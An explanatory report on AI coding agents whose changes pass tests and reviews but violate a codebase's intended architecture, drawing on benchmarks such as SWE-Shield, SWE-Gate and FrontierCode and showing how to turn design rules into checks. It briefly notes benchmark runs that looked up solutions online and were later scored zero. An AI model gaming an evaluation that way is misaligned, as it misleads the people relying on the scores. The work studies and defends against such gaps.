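# Detecting AI agent changes that pass every local check but violate a system's overall design

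## Why a change can pass every check and still damage the design

A large computer program's behaviour is what it does when it runs. Its design is how its developers have divided it into parts, what job each part has, and which parts may use which others. A change can keep the behaviour correct and still violate the design. The harm usually appears later, when someone needs to change the program again and finds that a fix in one place is no longer enough.

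For as long as people have written large programs, they have made changes that pass every check but damage the design. AI coding agents now make them too, and most teams check the behaviour of an agent's code far more than its design.

### How an agent's change reaches the codebase

*Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) defines a coding agent as a large language model that runs in a loop, with access to tools, to complete a given goal. The model itself only produces text. Software around it turns some of that text into actions, such as opening a file, editing it or running a command, and adds the result to what the model reads next. To add a feature, an agent might first search the project for relevant files, then edit them until the code compiles (the computer can translate it into a runnable program) and the tests pass.

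A test is a short program that runs part of the software on a known input and compares the result with the expected one. Two other automatic checks are common. A type check confirms, for example, that a function expecting a number never receives text, and a lint rule flags untidy or suspicious patterns in the code. When the work is done, the agent or its user opens a pull request, which GitHub's *About pull requests* describes as a proposal to merge code changes from one branch into another. A reviewer then reads the diff, the list of lines the change adds and removes, and accepts the change or asks for revisions.

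Tests, type checks, lint rules and most reviews are local checks because each covers one change or one part of the system. Their limits have long been known. In *A model of large program development*, a study of IBM's OS/360 operating system, Belady and Lehman (1976) noted that tests can reveal wrong behaviour but cannot show that a program has no faults. They added that what tests reveal depends on how their designers see the whole program.

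### Modules, dependencies and layers

Developers divide a project's source code, or codebase, into modules, which are files or groups of files that each have one job. One module depends on another when it uses something the other provides, so a change to the second can break the first. In most programming languages, a dependency appears as an import line at the top of a file.

Developers usually group the modules of a large system into layers, which Microsoft's *Layered Application Guidelines* define as logical groupings of functionality that may all run on the same machine. A typical web application has a presentation layer that handles browser requests, a business layer that applies the company's rules, and a data-access layer that reads and writes the database. A layering rule states which parts may depend on which, and the strict version lets each layer call only the one directly beneath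 it. This limits how far the effects of a change spread. In an example from O'Reilly's *Layered Architecture*, a team can replace the framework that produces its web pages without changing the business layer, as long as the interface between the presentation and business layers stays the same.

An architectural invariant is a structural rule that should hold across the whole system at all times, such as "only the data-access layer queries the database". Invariants are one kind of design constraint, a project-specific rule that limits how developers may make a change, beyond what the change must do. Both reflect the design intent, which is all the decisions about how the system should be organised, many of which exist only in people's heads. *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026) points out that such rules often appear only in contributor guides, or nowhere. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*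 (2026) cites a study of 395 developers whose architecture documentation was mostly incomplete, informal and outdated. Those developers also seldom did conformance checking, which compares the dependencies in the code with those the design allows.

### A cache that bypasses the data-access layer

*Beyond the 'Diff'* (Casserini, Facchini and Ferrario, 2026) illustrates the problem with a hypothetical example. A web application has a written rule that all database access must go through a dedicated data-access layer. A user asks a coding agent to "add a caching layer to speed up the product catalog". A cache keeps recent answers in memory so that the application does not have to repeat the same database queries.

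The agent adds a cache to the controller, the code that answers requests for the catalogue. To fill the cache with product data, the agent writes a database query directly into the controller, bypassing the data-access layer.

The code compiles, the existing unit tests (tests of single small parts) pass, and the catalogue responds faster, as the user wanted. The diff adds one import and one query call, and both look ordinary. Anyone who judges the agent's work only by its end result (outcome-based verification) would accept the change.

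Suppose the data-access layer also hides products that the shop has withdrawn from sale. The new query skips that code, so withdrawn products can reappear in the catalogue, and no test will fail unless someone has written one that withdraws a product and then requests the cached page. Or suppose that six months later developers rename a database column and update only the data-access layer, because the design says every query is there. The catalogue then breaks because the new query still uses the old name. The rule was useful because developers could rely on it without reading the rest of the code, but after this merge they no longer can, and nobody has told them.

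In the scenario, the agent's plan contains the line "query the database directly from the controller for lower latency". Casserini and colleagues propose monitoring such reasoning alongside the diff.

### Three kinds of global property

The cache breaks a rule about how two parts of the system connect. Local checks also miss new code that repeats code elsewhere in the system, and code that grows slowly over time. An overseer has to look in a different place to find each kind of problem.

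Take the forbidden link first. In the catalogue example it comes down to two lines:

```
// file: web/catalogue_controller.ts
import { query } from "../database/connection";
```

The same import would be acceptable in a file in the data-access layer. To detect the violation, an overseer needs the layering rule, a list of which files belong to which layer, and the imports. With these, a program can compare the imports against the rule.

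But components can also depend on each other without an import. The developers of Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's code editor, give AI assistants a written rule that one component must not use another's storage keys, the names under which it saves its settings. *ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) describes how an agent might break this rule. Asked to make user preferences persist between sessions, the agent finds that another component already stores related settings, and it reads and writes that component's keys directly. The two components now depend on each other through a shared piece of text. To detect this, a person or an LLM judge (a large language model asked whether a change satisfies a stated rule) must know who owns the key and judge whether the change breaks the rule. Sharma drew up the scenario as an illustration after informal conversations with an agent, so it doesn't show how often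 this happens.

A match between new code and distant existing code looks like this:

```
orders/receipt.ts   (new)       function formatPrice(cents) { ... }
billing/money.ts    (existing)  function toCurrency(amount) { ... }
```

The new function is a problem only because it duplicates an old one, which does not appear in the diff. An overseer has to search the rest of the codebase to find the old function, and a search by name would fail here. If the company later changes how it rounds prices, somebody will probably update one function and miss the other. Researchers call this kind of duplicate a code clone, whether it shares the original's text, its structure or only its behaviour.

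Agents can duplicate much more than a single function. Helwig (2026) reports in *Memory as Infrastructure* that early in a long research project, three consecutive agent sessions each proposed building a subsystem that already existed, unused, in the codebase. The project has since grown to 633,446 lines in 1,936 code files. Unlike the catalogue cache, which is an invented example, this case was observed, though it comes from one developer's account of one project.

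Then there are totals that grow by small, acceptable steps:

```
change 1:   checkout.ts    300 ->   330 lines,  10 -> 11 imports
change 60:  checkout.ts  2,070 -> 2,100 lines,  69 -> 70 imports
```

Suppose each change adds thirty lines and one import. A reviewer who looks only at the added lines has no more reason to reject the sixtieth change than the first, and there may be no rule that either one breaks. The overseer needs to measure the same quantity over many changes and compare it with a limit the team set before the code came close to it. Teams can track the number of architectural smells the same way. These are recurring bad patterns in a system's dependency graph, such as a cycle in which two packages depend on each other.

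### Drift, erosion and Lehman's law

Software researchers named this kind of damage long before coding agents existed. *Foundations for the Study of Software Architecture* (Perry and Wolf, 1992) distinguishes two reasons systems become harder to change. Architectural erosion comes from violations of the architecture, which the paper compares to removing load-bearing walls from a building. Architectural drift comes from "insensitivity about the architecture". People add things without breaking any rule but also without regard to the overall form, and the system loses coherence. Drift leads to inflexibility more than to disaster, but it also obscures the design, which makes later violations easier.

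By this distinction, the query in the controller is erosion. The growing checkout file is drift, and so is the second price formatter, unless the project has a rule against duplicating such functions. To detect erosion, an overseer needs a rule to check the code against. Such checks can miss drift, which can continue for years without breaking any rule.

The term "architecture erosion" has been used more loosely since 1992, and it now commonly means the whole growing gap between the intended design and the code as built. *Understanding software architecture erosion* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2021), a review of 73 studies, uses it in roughly this sense but excludes temporary violations that last only a version or two. The review also describes an "incubation period" during which a system performs well although its internal structure has already eroded. Good performance is therefore weak evidence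 about the state of the design.

The best-known general claim about the process is Belady and Lehman's law of increasing entropy, which holds that a system's "unstructuredness" increases with time "unless specific work is executed to maintain or reduce it". Lehman renamed it the law of increasing complexity in 1978. The original data covered only 21 observations from OS/360, and Belady and Lehman measured complexity as the share of modules that developers had handled in each release, a definition they called "clearly inadequate".

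Later evidence mostly goes against the law. *The Evolution of the Laws of Software Evolution* (Herraiz, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2013) compares nine studies of open-source software, eight of which contradict the law at least in part. Many of the eight relied on size, on the reasoning that increasing complexity should slow growth, but in several projects growth accelerated. A study of Linux measured complexity directly and found that the average was falling because developers kept adding small, simple functions. Neither measure compares the code with an intended design, so these results do not settle whether designs erode, but they do count against treating erosion as certain. The law is also conditional, so a project whose developers keep repairing its structure would satisfy it without getting worse.

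### What may differ when agents write the code

People erode software designs even without agents. *Architectural Degradation* (Ahmad, Su and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 108 studies from 1992 to 2024 and found causes such as poor documentation, hasty fixes and the loss of knowledge. Arguments that agents make this erosion worse usually cite their limited context, their lack of memory or the volume of code they produce. These explanations are hypotheses until someone compares the code that agents and people produce.

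A large codebase does not fit in an agent's context window, the limited amount of text that a model can take into account at once. Anthropic's documentation for its agent, Claude Code, says the window holds the user's instructions, the files the agent has read, its own responses and some material the user never sees. An agent may therefore solve a problem without knowing about a relevant rule or component elsewhere in the codebase. Sharma imagines an agent that writes a small utility for tidying file paths and puts it next to the code that calls it, although Visual Studio Code's layering requires it to be in the foundation layer. Casserini and colleagues warn that an agent might also remove an odd-looking delay from old code without knowing that the delay prevents a rare fault.

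Two things weaken this argument. Agents can search a codebase with their tools, so they may still be able to reach what is outside the window. And in all three sessions that Helwig describes, the relevant design documents were in the context but the agent did not use them, a problem that a larger window would not obviously fix.

Current agents keep some information between sessions, so "no memory between sessions" is too strong. According to Anthropic, each Claude Code session begins with a fresh context window, but the agent keeps notes it wrote for itself and reads context files written by people, such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, at the start of the session. The documentation describes both as context, not enforced configuration. A more careful form of the hypothesis is that an agent begins each session with only what has been written down, and may not follow all of it. A developer who has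 worked on a system for five years also knows a lot that nobody wrote down.

Volume is the easiest of the three to document. Robbes and colleagues examined 128,018 projects on GitHub and estimated that between 22% and 29% had adopted coding agents by February 2026, and between 32% and 38% by the end of May. Commits (saved sets of changes) made with an agent's help were larger than those by people alone. On December 1, 2026, Amplifying (2026), an analytics firm, found a visible sign of an agent on 17.8% of the 1,990 most recent public pull requests. Developers can switch such signs off, so the true share may be higher. These figures don't show that an agent's change is more likely to damage a design than a person's. The concern is that if the amount of code rises and reviewers' time does not, each change gets less attention, and the first thing reviewers skip may well be the slow work of comparing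 it with the rest of the system.

### When a departure from the design is deliberate

Some violations are good engineering. Microsoft's *Layered Application* describes relaxed layering, in which an upper layer bypasses the layers in between and calls a lower one directly, commonly when the presentation layer calls the data-access layer. O'Reilly's chapter also says it sometimes makes sense for layers to be open, so that callers may skip them. Neither would excuse the catalogue cache's query as it stands, because even relaxed layering reaches the database through the data-access layer. But a team could have reasons to allow the query, for instance if it had measured the delay and found it intolerable.

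The intended design can also change. Li, Liang and colleagues treat the intended architecture as the one developers currently want, which may differ from the one they first documented. In a later study, *Warnings* (2023), Li, Liang and Avgeriou accept that a few temporary violations might do no harm, but see danger in letting them accumulate. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* reports that teams rarely fix the violations that conformance tools find. This common finding is hard to interpret because teams may be neglecting the violations or may no longer believe in the rule.

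A violation may not be an error, so the team has to decide how to handle it. For the catalogue, the team can move the query into the data-access layer and let the cache call it there, keep the query as an exception with a written reason, or change the rule for everyone. Perry and Wolf suggest a useful test, which is whether the rule is "load-bearing" or decoration. If the data-access layer is where the shop hides withdrawn products, the exception is a bad idea no matter how fast the page loads. The team has to record its choice, because an approved bypass and an accidental one can produce the same diff.

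## What passing tests shows about design, and what it does not

Two programs that behave the same way get the same result from every behavioural test, even if their code is organised differently. If one follows the intended design and the other violates it, adding more behavioural tests will not tell them apart.

### Programs that behave alike

If programs P and Q produce the same output for every possible input, then P passes any test suite that Q passes, no matter how many inputs the suite includes.

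Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, give a small real example. They work at Cognition, which sells a coding agent called Devin, and FrontierCode is its benchmark of whether agents write code that a project would accept. One task asks the agent to send every warning in a C++ program through a new function, `LOG_WARNING()`. Simplified, the version the task requires and the version Claude Opus 4.8 usually wrote look like this:

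```
// accepted: the whole message goes through the new function
LOG_WARNING() << "First line\n"
              << "Second line\n";

// rejected: only the first line does
LOG_WARNING() << "First line\n";
std::cerr     << "Second line\n";
```

Both versions print the same text in the same place, but the rejected one relies on `LOG_WARNING()` and `std::cerr` (the program's standard channel for error messages) always being the same stream. If a developer later redirects warnings to a file, the first line of each message will go to the file and the rest will stay on the screen.

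A violation can also survive because nobody tested the right input, and in that case the remedy is to add the missing test. In the catalogue example, a test that includes withdrawn products would catch them reappearing on the page. But if the agent also copies the filter for withdrawn products into its query, the page is correct, and no test of the page can reveal that the controller bypasses the data-access layer.

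Missing inputs are common even in well-known test suites. The SWE-bench benchmark, for example, gives agents real bug reports and requests from open-source projects to resolve, and uses tests to check each fix. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites an audit that added tests to SWE-bench and found 36 tasks with too few tests and 345 patches that the benchmark had wrongly counted as passing. Better tests of behaviour can fix that kind of error, but they would not help with the `LOG_WARNING()` patch.

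Developers can also test the structure itself, and then the argument from equal behaviour no longer applies. A few lines are enough for the catalogue:

```
for file in files_in("web/"):
    assert "database/connection" not in imports_of(file)
```

This test reads the source files, without loading the catalogue page, and fails if any file in the web layer imports the database connection. But someone has to know the rule before they can write the test. *Agentic Synthesis against Counterexample-Supplemented Sketches* (2026) describes patches that pass every test but break a rule that an expert knows and hasn't written down. It recommends that when the expert rejects such a patch, the team store the example in the repository with the rule, because otherwise the same patch can pass again.

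### When a design fault becomes visible

Poor structure sometimes causes a fault that users notice, often much later. *Does Pass Rate Tell the Whole Story?* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in Django, a Python framework for building websites, where some database queries returned duplicate results. A contributor added a call to `distinct()` to remove the duplicates, and the maintainers accepted the patch because it passed all the tests. They later reverted it after finding that `distinct()` did not handle the duplicates correctly on PostgreSQL, one of the databases that Django supports. The issue stayed open for almost ten years, until reviewers compared three possible solutions and chose `Exists()`.

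Yu and colleagues then gave the same issue to Live-SWE-agent, a coding agent running on Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Its patch also used `distinct()` and passed every test in SWE-bench.

In this case, running the right test on PostgreSQL could have exposed the fault. The first contributor and the agent both missed a design consideration, which is that a change to Django has to work on every database its users might choose. If they had known that, they would have known which test to write. Agents aren't alone in making this mistake, since a person made it first and other people approved it.

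### SWE-Shield: tests and design constraints on the same patches

Yu and colleagues built a benchmark, SWE-Shield, to measure how often patches pass the tests but break a project's design constraints. It has 495 issues and 1,787 constraints. DesignHunter, a tool based on large language models, extracted the constraints from past code reviews, and human annotators checked that each one was relevant to its issue.

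The issues come from two existing benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified supplied 236 issues from Django and the mathematics library SymPy, with patches averaging 13 changed lines. SWE-bench Pro supplied 259 issues from Ansible, Teleport, Flipt and Open Library, with patches averaging 198 lines.

Many of the constraints are narrower than a layering rule. One requires a Django file-locking function to catch only `BlockingIOError`, because catching the broader `OSError` would break compatibility with older code. Another requires reusing minimum and maximum functions where they already exist. The results therefore cover design constraints in general and do not measure architectural violations separately.

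Three language models judge each patch against each design constraint. Each model reads the issue, the constraint and the patch, and decides whether the constraint applies to the code that the patch changes. If it does, the model labels the constraint "satisfied" or "violated", and if not, "neutral". A label of satisfied or violated needs two of the three votes, and otherwise the constraint is labeled neutral. A patch violates the design if it violates any constraint, satisfies the design if at least one constraint applies and it violates none, and is neutral if no constraint applies.

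At least two of the three models agreed on these verdicts in 95.25% of cases, but three models picking among three labels at random would do so 78% of the time. Comparing the models with people is a more useful check of reliability. Two experienced developers checked a sample of 318 patches, and their labels matched the models' in 80.8% of cases. Yu and colleagues also report a Cohen's kappa, which is agreement corrected for chance, of 0.79. The two figures probably come from different comparisons, since 80.8% agreement on three labels normally gives a kappa of about 0.71 at most. The models and the developers disagreed on about one judgement in five, so small differences between agents mean little.

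The agents did not receive the constraints in the main experiment. All the models date from 2025, and the newest, Gemini 3 Pro, is from November. In the table below, the "predicted" column is the share of patches that would both pass the tests and satisfy the design if the two were unrelated.

| Agent and model | Issues from | Passes tests | Satisfies design | Both, predicted | Both, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
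| SWE-agent, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Pro | 13.4% | 41.5% | 5.6% | 4.7% |
| SWE-agent, Kimi K2 | Pro | 18.2% | 40.7% | 7.4% | 7.5% |
| SWE-agent, GPT-5 | Pro | 30.4% | 41.1% | 12.5% | 13.8% |
| SWE-agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Pro | 42.7% | 50.2% | 21.4% | 22.5% |
| Lingxi, Kimi K2 | Verified | 70.3% | 32.6% | 22.9% | 25.6% |
| Sonar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Verified | 73.8% | 39.2% | 28.9% | 30.0% |
| Live-SWE-agent, Gemini 3 Pro | Verified | 77.0% | 42.8% | 32.9% | 34.6% |

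On the Pro issues, the best model passed the tests three times as often as the worst, but the rates at which models satisfied the design ranged only from 41% to 50%.

The row for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the Pro issues shows how the prediction works. Its patches passed the tests on 42.69% of issues and satisfied the design on 50.20%. If the two were independent, 0.4269 × 0.5020, or 21.4%, would do both. The observed share is 22.53%. These percentages imply 253 patches, so the difference is about three patches. Here is the whole breakdown:

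| | Satisfies design | Violates design, or neutral | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes tests | 22.53% | 20.16% | 42.69% |
| Fails tests | 27.67% | 29.64% | 57.31% |
| Total | 50.20% | 49.80% | 100% |

In the middle column, the original paper labels the two cells "P&V" and "F&V", for patches that violate the design and pass or fail the tests, but both cells also include neutral patches. The 49.80% for this agent combines the 37.15% of its patches that violated a constraint with the 12.65% that were neutral. Between 18% and 47% of the agent's passing patches violated a constraint, depending on how many of the neutral patches passed the tests, which the paper does not report. For the three agents on the Verified issues, the minimum calculated the same way is 27% to 29%, if the verdicts are right.

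Yu and colleagues measure the relationship with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no association) to 1 (each result determines the other). For a table with two rows and two columns,

V = √(χ² / n)

where n is the number of patches and χ² measures how far the observed counts are from those that independence predicts. Across the seven agents V ranges from 0 to 0.12, and no association is statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The paper concludes that passing the tests is a poor guide to whether a patch respects the design.

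That conclusion is reasonable, but less certain than the near-zero figures suggest. With about 250 patches per agent, the study could easily miss a weak association, and in six of the seven rows, slightly more patches both pass the tests and satisfy the constraints than independence predicts. Mistakes by the judges also tend to push V towards zero. The paper says it excluded neutral cases from this calculation, but counting neutral patches as violations, with the usual continuity correction, exactly reproduces the published values for Lingxi and for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the Pro issues. The statistic therefore compares satisfying patches with all the others, which differs slightly from testing whether passing patches violate constraints less often.

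Yu and colleagues found that some of the developers' accepted patches break relevant constraints, but they do not report how many, so we can't conclude from the study that agents do worse than the projects' own contributors.

In a further experiment, the agents received the constraints for each issue and revised their first patches. Claude Sonnet 4.5's violation rate fell from 37.15% to 30.80%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 39.92% to 35.27%. Every model still violated constraints on more than 30% of issues. Some of the improvement may come from having a second attempt, because the experiment did not test patches revised without the constraints. All the models except GPT-5 also passed the tests less often after revising.

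In one revised patch, the agent identified Django's existing minimum and maximum functions as the ones to reuse but did not make them the first choice, so the code still used its own version in some cases. Telling an agent the rule helps, but someone still has to check the result.

### When tests check the constraints too

*SWE-Gate* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a more recent benchmark, uses tests instead of the language-model judges used in SWE-Shield. It has 303 repair tasks from 75 Python projects, built around requirements from real code reviews. Every task has a functional test for the bug and a separate test for the reviewer's requirement. In one task, the agent must make a program raise an error when it meets an unsupported data type, and the reviewer's requirement is that the error message name the type.

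The agents received the requirement in plain words, but 221 (34%) of the 644 repairs that passed the functional tests violated it. GPT-5.5, the strongest of the four models, violated it in 67 of 227 passing repairs (29.5%). When He and colleagues left the requirement out of the instructions, that rate rose to 45.4%.

As in SWE-Shield, stating the constraint helped but left about three violations in ten. Some models also fixed fewer bugs when the constraint was stated. GPT-5.4-mini, for example, fixed the bug itself in 71.6% of tasks without the constraint and 61.7% with it. Each model made only one attempt per task, so chance may explain part of the difference.

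These models are newer than SWE-Shield's, except for GPT-4o-mini, which dates from 2024 and contributed only 28 of the passing repairs. Tests also give more repeatable results than judges. But SWE-Gate can include only requirements that a test can check, and half of its tasks involve how a program reports errors. Most of these violations change behaviour that the functional tests didn't cover, so they are evidence of missing tests more than of hidden structure.

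He and colleagues also designed every task so that a natural-looking repair would break the requirement. The 34% therefore does not estimate how often agents break such requirements in ordinary work.

GPT-5.5 did relatively badly on requirements that reach beyond the reported bug. Its passing repairs met 63.0% of the requirements to cover related cases and 62.5% of those to clean up resources such as open files. They met 81.6% of the requirements that only involved distinguishing a missing value from an empty one.

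### Working code under structural rules

*Constraint Decay* (Dente, Satriani and Papotti, 2026) found that agents following structural rules often produce code that doesn't work, whereas the agents discussed so far produced working code that broke a constraint.

Dente and colleagues had agents build the server for a blogging site from scratch. Every task used the same API contract, which specifies the requests a server must accept and the answers it must give, so the same tests could check every version. The test suite sends 32 requests and makes 291 checks, called assertions. The researchers varied the structural requirements across eight web frameworks, which gave 80 tasks. The instructions could prescribe a four-layer architecture, a particular database, and an object-relational mapper, which is a library that converts between database tables and the objects in a program. The tasks ranged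 from the simplest, with none of these requirements, to the hardest, with all three.

After the tests, three static verifiers (programs that inspect source code without running it) checked whether the agent had followed the requirements. A violation reduced the run's score to zero.

Among the more capable combinations of agent and model, the average share of assertions passed fell by 30 percentage points between the simplest and hardest tasks, a figure Dente and colleagues also give in the version published at the COLM conference in October 2026. The fall varied a lot. With an agent called OpenHands, MiniMax-M2.5 fell from 95.6% to 78.6%, while Qwen3-Coder-Next fell from 73.0% to 27.6%. The models date from 2025 and early 2026, and three of them, MiniMax-M2.5, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.2, ran on only 16 of the 80 tasks.

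Almost none of the 30-point fall comes from broken architectural rules, so it does not measure how often agents break them. Without the penalty for violations, the fall is still 28 points. The verifiers found violations in at most 0.7% of the runs that had structural requirements and passed the tests. The agents mostly built the structure they were told to build, and the ordinary tests caught the resulting faults.

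The drop in scores also depended on the kind of requirement. Requiring PostgreSQL lowered scores by 19.3 points on average, compared with 14.3 for SQLite, a simpler database, and 9.1 for the layered architecture. Requiring a database adds work as well as structure, because the agent has to write correct queries and get the connection running. The most common faults in the code were in this database work.

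The 0.7% also needs some caution because the verifier is looser than the prompt. The prompt required each layer to depend only on the layer below it. The verifier accepts any program that has at least three of the four layers in separate directories, as long as no lower layer imports from a higher one. A request handler that skips the business layer and imports the data-access code directly would pass. This is close to the catalogue cache's shortcut, so the experiment does not measure how often agents take that shortcut.

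SWE-Shield and Constraint Decay conflict less than they first appear to. The agents in Constraint Decay started with an empty project and a short list of explicit rules, while those in SWE-Shield worked in large existing projects where the rules were scattered across years of reviews. Agents may well follow a few prominent rules and still miss many obscure ones.

Dente and colleagues also removed features from existing projects and asked agents to put them back, which is closer to ordinary development. Only GPT-5.2 completely restored more than half of the features, and only with one of the two agents. Success in these 20 tasks meant only passing tests, so the result doesn't show whether the restored features fit each project's design.

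### Whether maintainers would merge the change

Another way to judge a patch is to ask the project's maintainers. For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers of three Python projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) to review 296 AI-written patches, 265 of which had passed SWE-bench's tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each patch. The patches came from five models, released between June 2024 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and September 2025 (Claude Sonnet 4.5).

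METR also had the maintainers review 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged years earlier. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, which shows how much such decisions vary. METR therefore expressed each model's result as a share of that 68%, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. After this adjustment, maintainers would still have rejected roughly half of the agents' passing patches. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower when judged by the maintainers than when judged by the tests.

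Not all of these rejections concern design. Maintainers could reject a patch for failing to solve the problem, breaking other code, or poor quality, which included poor style and ignoring the project's standards. In the first two cases, the tests had missed a functional fault. The human fixes in METR's sample also averaged about 17 changed lines, so the tasks gave little opportunity to duplicate a subsystem or add a dependency between layers. The study is good evidence that passing tests does not make a patch acceptable, but weaker evidence about architecture.

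METR warns against treating the result as a fixed limit on what agents can do. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor would normally revise a patch after review. The maintainers also worked without the automatic checks they usually have. Later models may do better, since most of the improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was in code quality.

Maintainers of 36 open-source projects helped write the 150 tasks in FrontierCode, a more recent benchmark, along with the conditions a patch must meet before they would merge it. A patch that fails any of these conditions scores zero, and the rest receive a weighted score for quality. When the benchmark launched in June 2026, Lu and colleagues reported that the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 51.8% on the full set, 34.3% on the hardest 100 tasks and 13.4% on the hardest 50.

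By October 5, LLM Reference's *FrontierCode Main* listed Claude Opus 5.5 at 54.6% on the 100-task set, using Cognition's own data. This is only a rough measure of progress because the benchmark changed in between. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the revised version gives zero to runs that looked up solutions on the internet, and Cognition has since moved its public leaderboard to version 2.0. The blocking conditions also include ordinary correctness tests, so the scores don't show how many of the remaining failures are `LOG_WARNING()` cases, in which the program works and only its structure is wrong.

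## Writing the intended design down so that it can be checked

A program can check a design rule only if someone has decided which files the rule covers and what those files must not do. Most teams start with something vaguer, such as a sentence in a contributor guide or a reviewer's old complaint. To turn it into a check, they have to find the rule, match its words to folders in the project, list the exceptions, run the check on the current code and record the existing violations.

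### Where the intended design is recorded

The most direct source is an architecture decision record, a short document in which a team states a decision about the design and the reasons for it. Few open-source projects keep them, according to research that Ghimire and Damian review in *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*. Context files are a more likely place to look. One study they cite found architectural content in 68.1% of 2,303 such files. It usually takes two forms:

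```
- `data/` reads and writes the database.
- Only `data/` may query the database.
```

The first line is a path claim, which tells the agent where something is. The second is a dependency rule, which limits what one part of the system may use. Ghimire and Damian checked both kinds against the code of 3,346 open-source projects.

The path claims were mostly accurate. The researchers' program could not find 5.3% of the 41,090 paths, but many of those were examples or files that appear only when the project is built, rather than mistakes. In a sample of 180 missing paths, 42% were real errors, so the estimated error rate is 5.3% × 42%, or about 2.2%. The same method gives 3.5% for READMEs, the introductory files meant for human readers. When a change to the code made a path claim wrong, developers or their agents fixed the claim 61% of the time, mostly in the same commit.

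However, the program checked only that each path exists. A line that describes `data/` as containing all database code would count as correct even if half of that code were elsewhere.

Other rules exist only in people's heads. Developers may find it easier to explain why they rejected a particular change than to list their rules from memory. Past code reviews contain many of these explanations.

### Extracting rules from past code reviews

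Yu and colleagues found SWE-Shield's constraints with a tool called DesignHunter. It first splits each review discussion into groups of six comments, because language models tend to overlook details in the middle of a long text. A model reads one group at a time, with the previous group as background, and records each design problem, the suggested solution and the reviewer's reasons. The model leaves out procedural remarks such as "please rebase".

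Projects don't adopt every suggestion reviewers make, so DesignHunter compares the first and final versions of the patch to see which were adopted. If the lines under discussion changed, a model judges whether the old code went against the suggestion and the new code follows it. If they did not change, the tool marks the suggestion as not adopted but keeps it as a possible alternative. The comparison covers only the file under discussion, so if a reviewer asks for a query to move from a controller to the data-access layer, it shows that the query left the controller but not where it went.

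DesignHunter then groups suggestions that concern the same problem. It gives each pair a score:

similarity = 0.8 × similarity in meaning + 0.2 × closeness in the review history

Two suggestions from the same discussion have a closeness of 1, and two from unrelated pull requests have a closeness of 0. The threshold for grouping is 0.6. Two suggestions with a similarity in meaning of 0.7 would score 0.76 and be grouped if they came from the same discussion, but would score 0.56 and stay separate if they came from unrelated pull requests.

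Finally, a model combines each group into one or more constraints. Each constraint contains a problem, the possible solutions, when each one is suitable, and example code. Every solution must link to an original suggestion, which makes it harder for the model to invent one. For example, the Django discussion about duplicate results compared `distinct()`, `dict.fromkeys()` and `Exists()`, so a constraint based on it could list all three with the conditions for using each.

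Yu and colleagues extracted 10,885 constraints this way. Two experienced developers checked a random sample of 374 and judged 90.4% of them valid. At that rate, about 1,000 of the full set would be invalid, so a team should review such constraints before enforcing them. The 90.4% does not measure how many constraints the tool missed. Matching constraints to particular tasks was less reliable than extracting them, and human annotators kept 1,787 of the 2,458 proposed matches (73%).

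### From a sentence to a check

The rule in the catalogue example was that only the data-access layer queries the database. Before a program can check this, someone has to define "the data-access layer" and "queries the database" in terms of files.

Suppose the data-access layer is the folder `data/`, and code can reach the database by importing either `database/connection`, the module that opens the connection, or `pg`, a PostgreSQL library. The word "only" means that the rule covers every folder outside `data/`. The short test in the previous section checked only `web/`, so it would miss a query in a folder called `reports/`.

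Some code outside `data/` has a good reason to use the database. The connection module itself needs the library, and so do the scripts in `migrations/` that change the layout of the tables. Tests may need to set up sample data. The full rule is then:

```
Rule:       Only the data-access layer queries the database.
Reason:     This layer hides products withdrawn from sale.
Covers:     all source files
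Exempt:     data/, database/, migrations/, tests/
Forbidden:  importing database/connection or pg
```

A few lines of code can check it:

```
EXEMPT    = ("data/", "database/", "migrations/", "tests/")
FORBIDDEN = {"database/connection", "pg"}

violations = set()
for file in source_files():
    if file.startswith(EXEMPT):
        continue
    for target in imports_of(file):
        if target in FORBIDDEN:
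            violations.add((file, target))
```

The function `imports_of` has to work out what each import refers to. For instance, the catalogue controller imports `../database/connection`, which the function must recognise as `database/connection`.

The check looks for imports because they are easier to find than queries. However, if `data/` contains a function that runs any query it receives, a controller could send its own query through that function and still pass the check.

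Ghimire and Damian put rules from real context files into much the same form. A language model proposed each translation and a person reviewed it. They found 357 sentences that stated a dependency rule, but could turn only 176 of them into checks. Some of the others named parts of the system that matched no folder. A team translating its own rules has an advantage because it can ask whoever wrote a sentence what they meant.

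Their results also show that translations can be wrong. The program flagged 51 rules as already violated on the day developers wrote them, but in 15 of these cases the translation did not match the sentence or left out a stated exception. In a sample of 40 rules that seemed to hold, five had violations that the program missed. It therefore makes sense to test a new check for both missed violations and false alarms, by adding a forbidden import to see whether the check fails and by reading some of the violations it reports.

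### Recording the violations that already exist

A new check will often fail the first time it runs. Ghimire and Damian confirmed by human review that existing code violated 33 of their 184 rules (18%) when developers wrote the rules down. (The 176 sentences gave 184 rules because some contained more than one.) In 26 of the 33 cases, every offending import was older than the project's first context file. One project told agents not to import `encoding/json` in business code that already imported it 107 times, and the count was still 107 at the end of the study.

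The 18% is not directly comparable with the 2.2% for path claims, because a single forbidden import anywhere in the project violates a rule, whereas a path claim is correct as long as the path exists. The study also followed the files for a median of only 67 days, so some teams may have fixed the old code later.

If a check fails on every change because of old code, developers are likely to ignore it or switch it off. The usual remedy is a baseline, a list of known violations that the check tolerates. Suppose the first run on the catalogue application, before the agent adds its cache, finds two:

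```
BASELINE = {
    ("reports/monthly_sales.ts", "database/connection"),
    ("web/admin_search.ts",      "database/connection"),
}

assert not (violations - BASELINE)   # fails on a new violation
assert not (BASELINE - violations)   # fails if a fixed one is still listed
```

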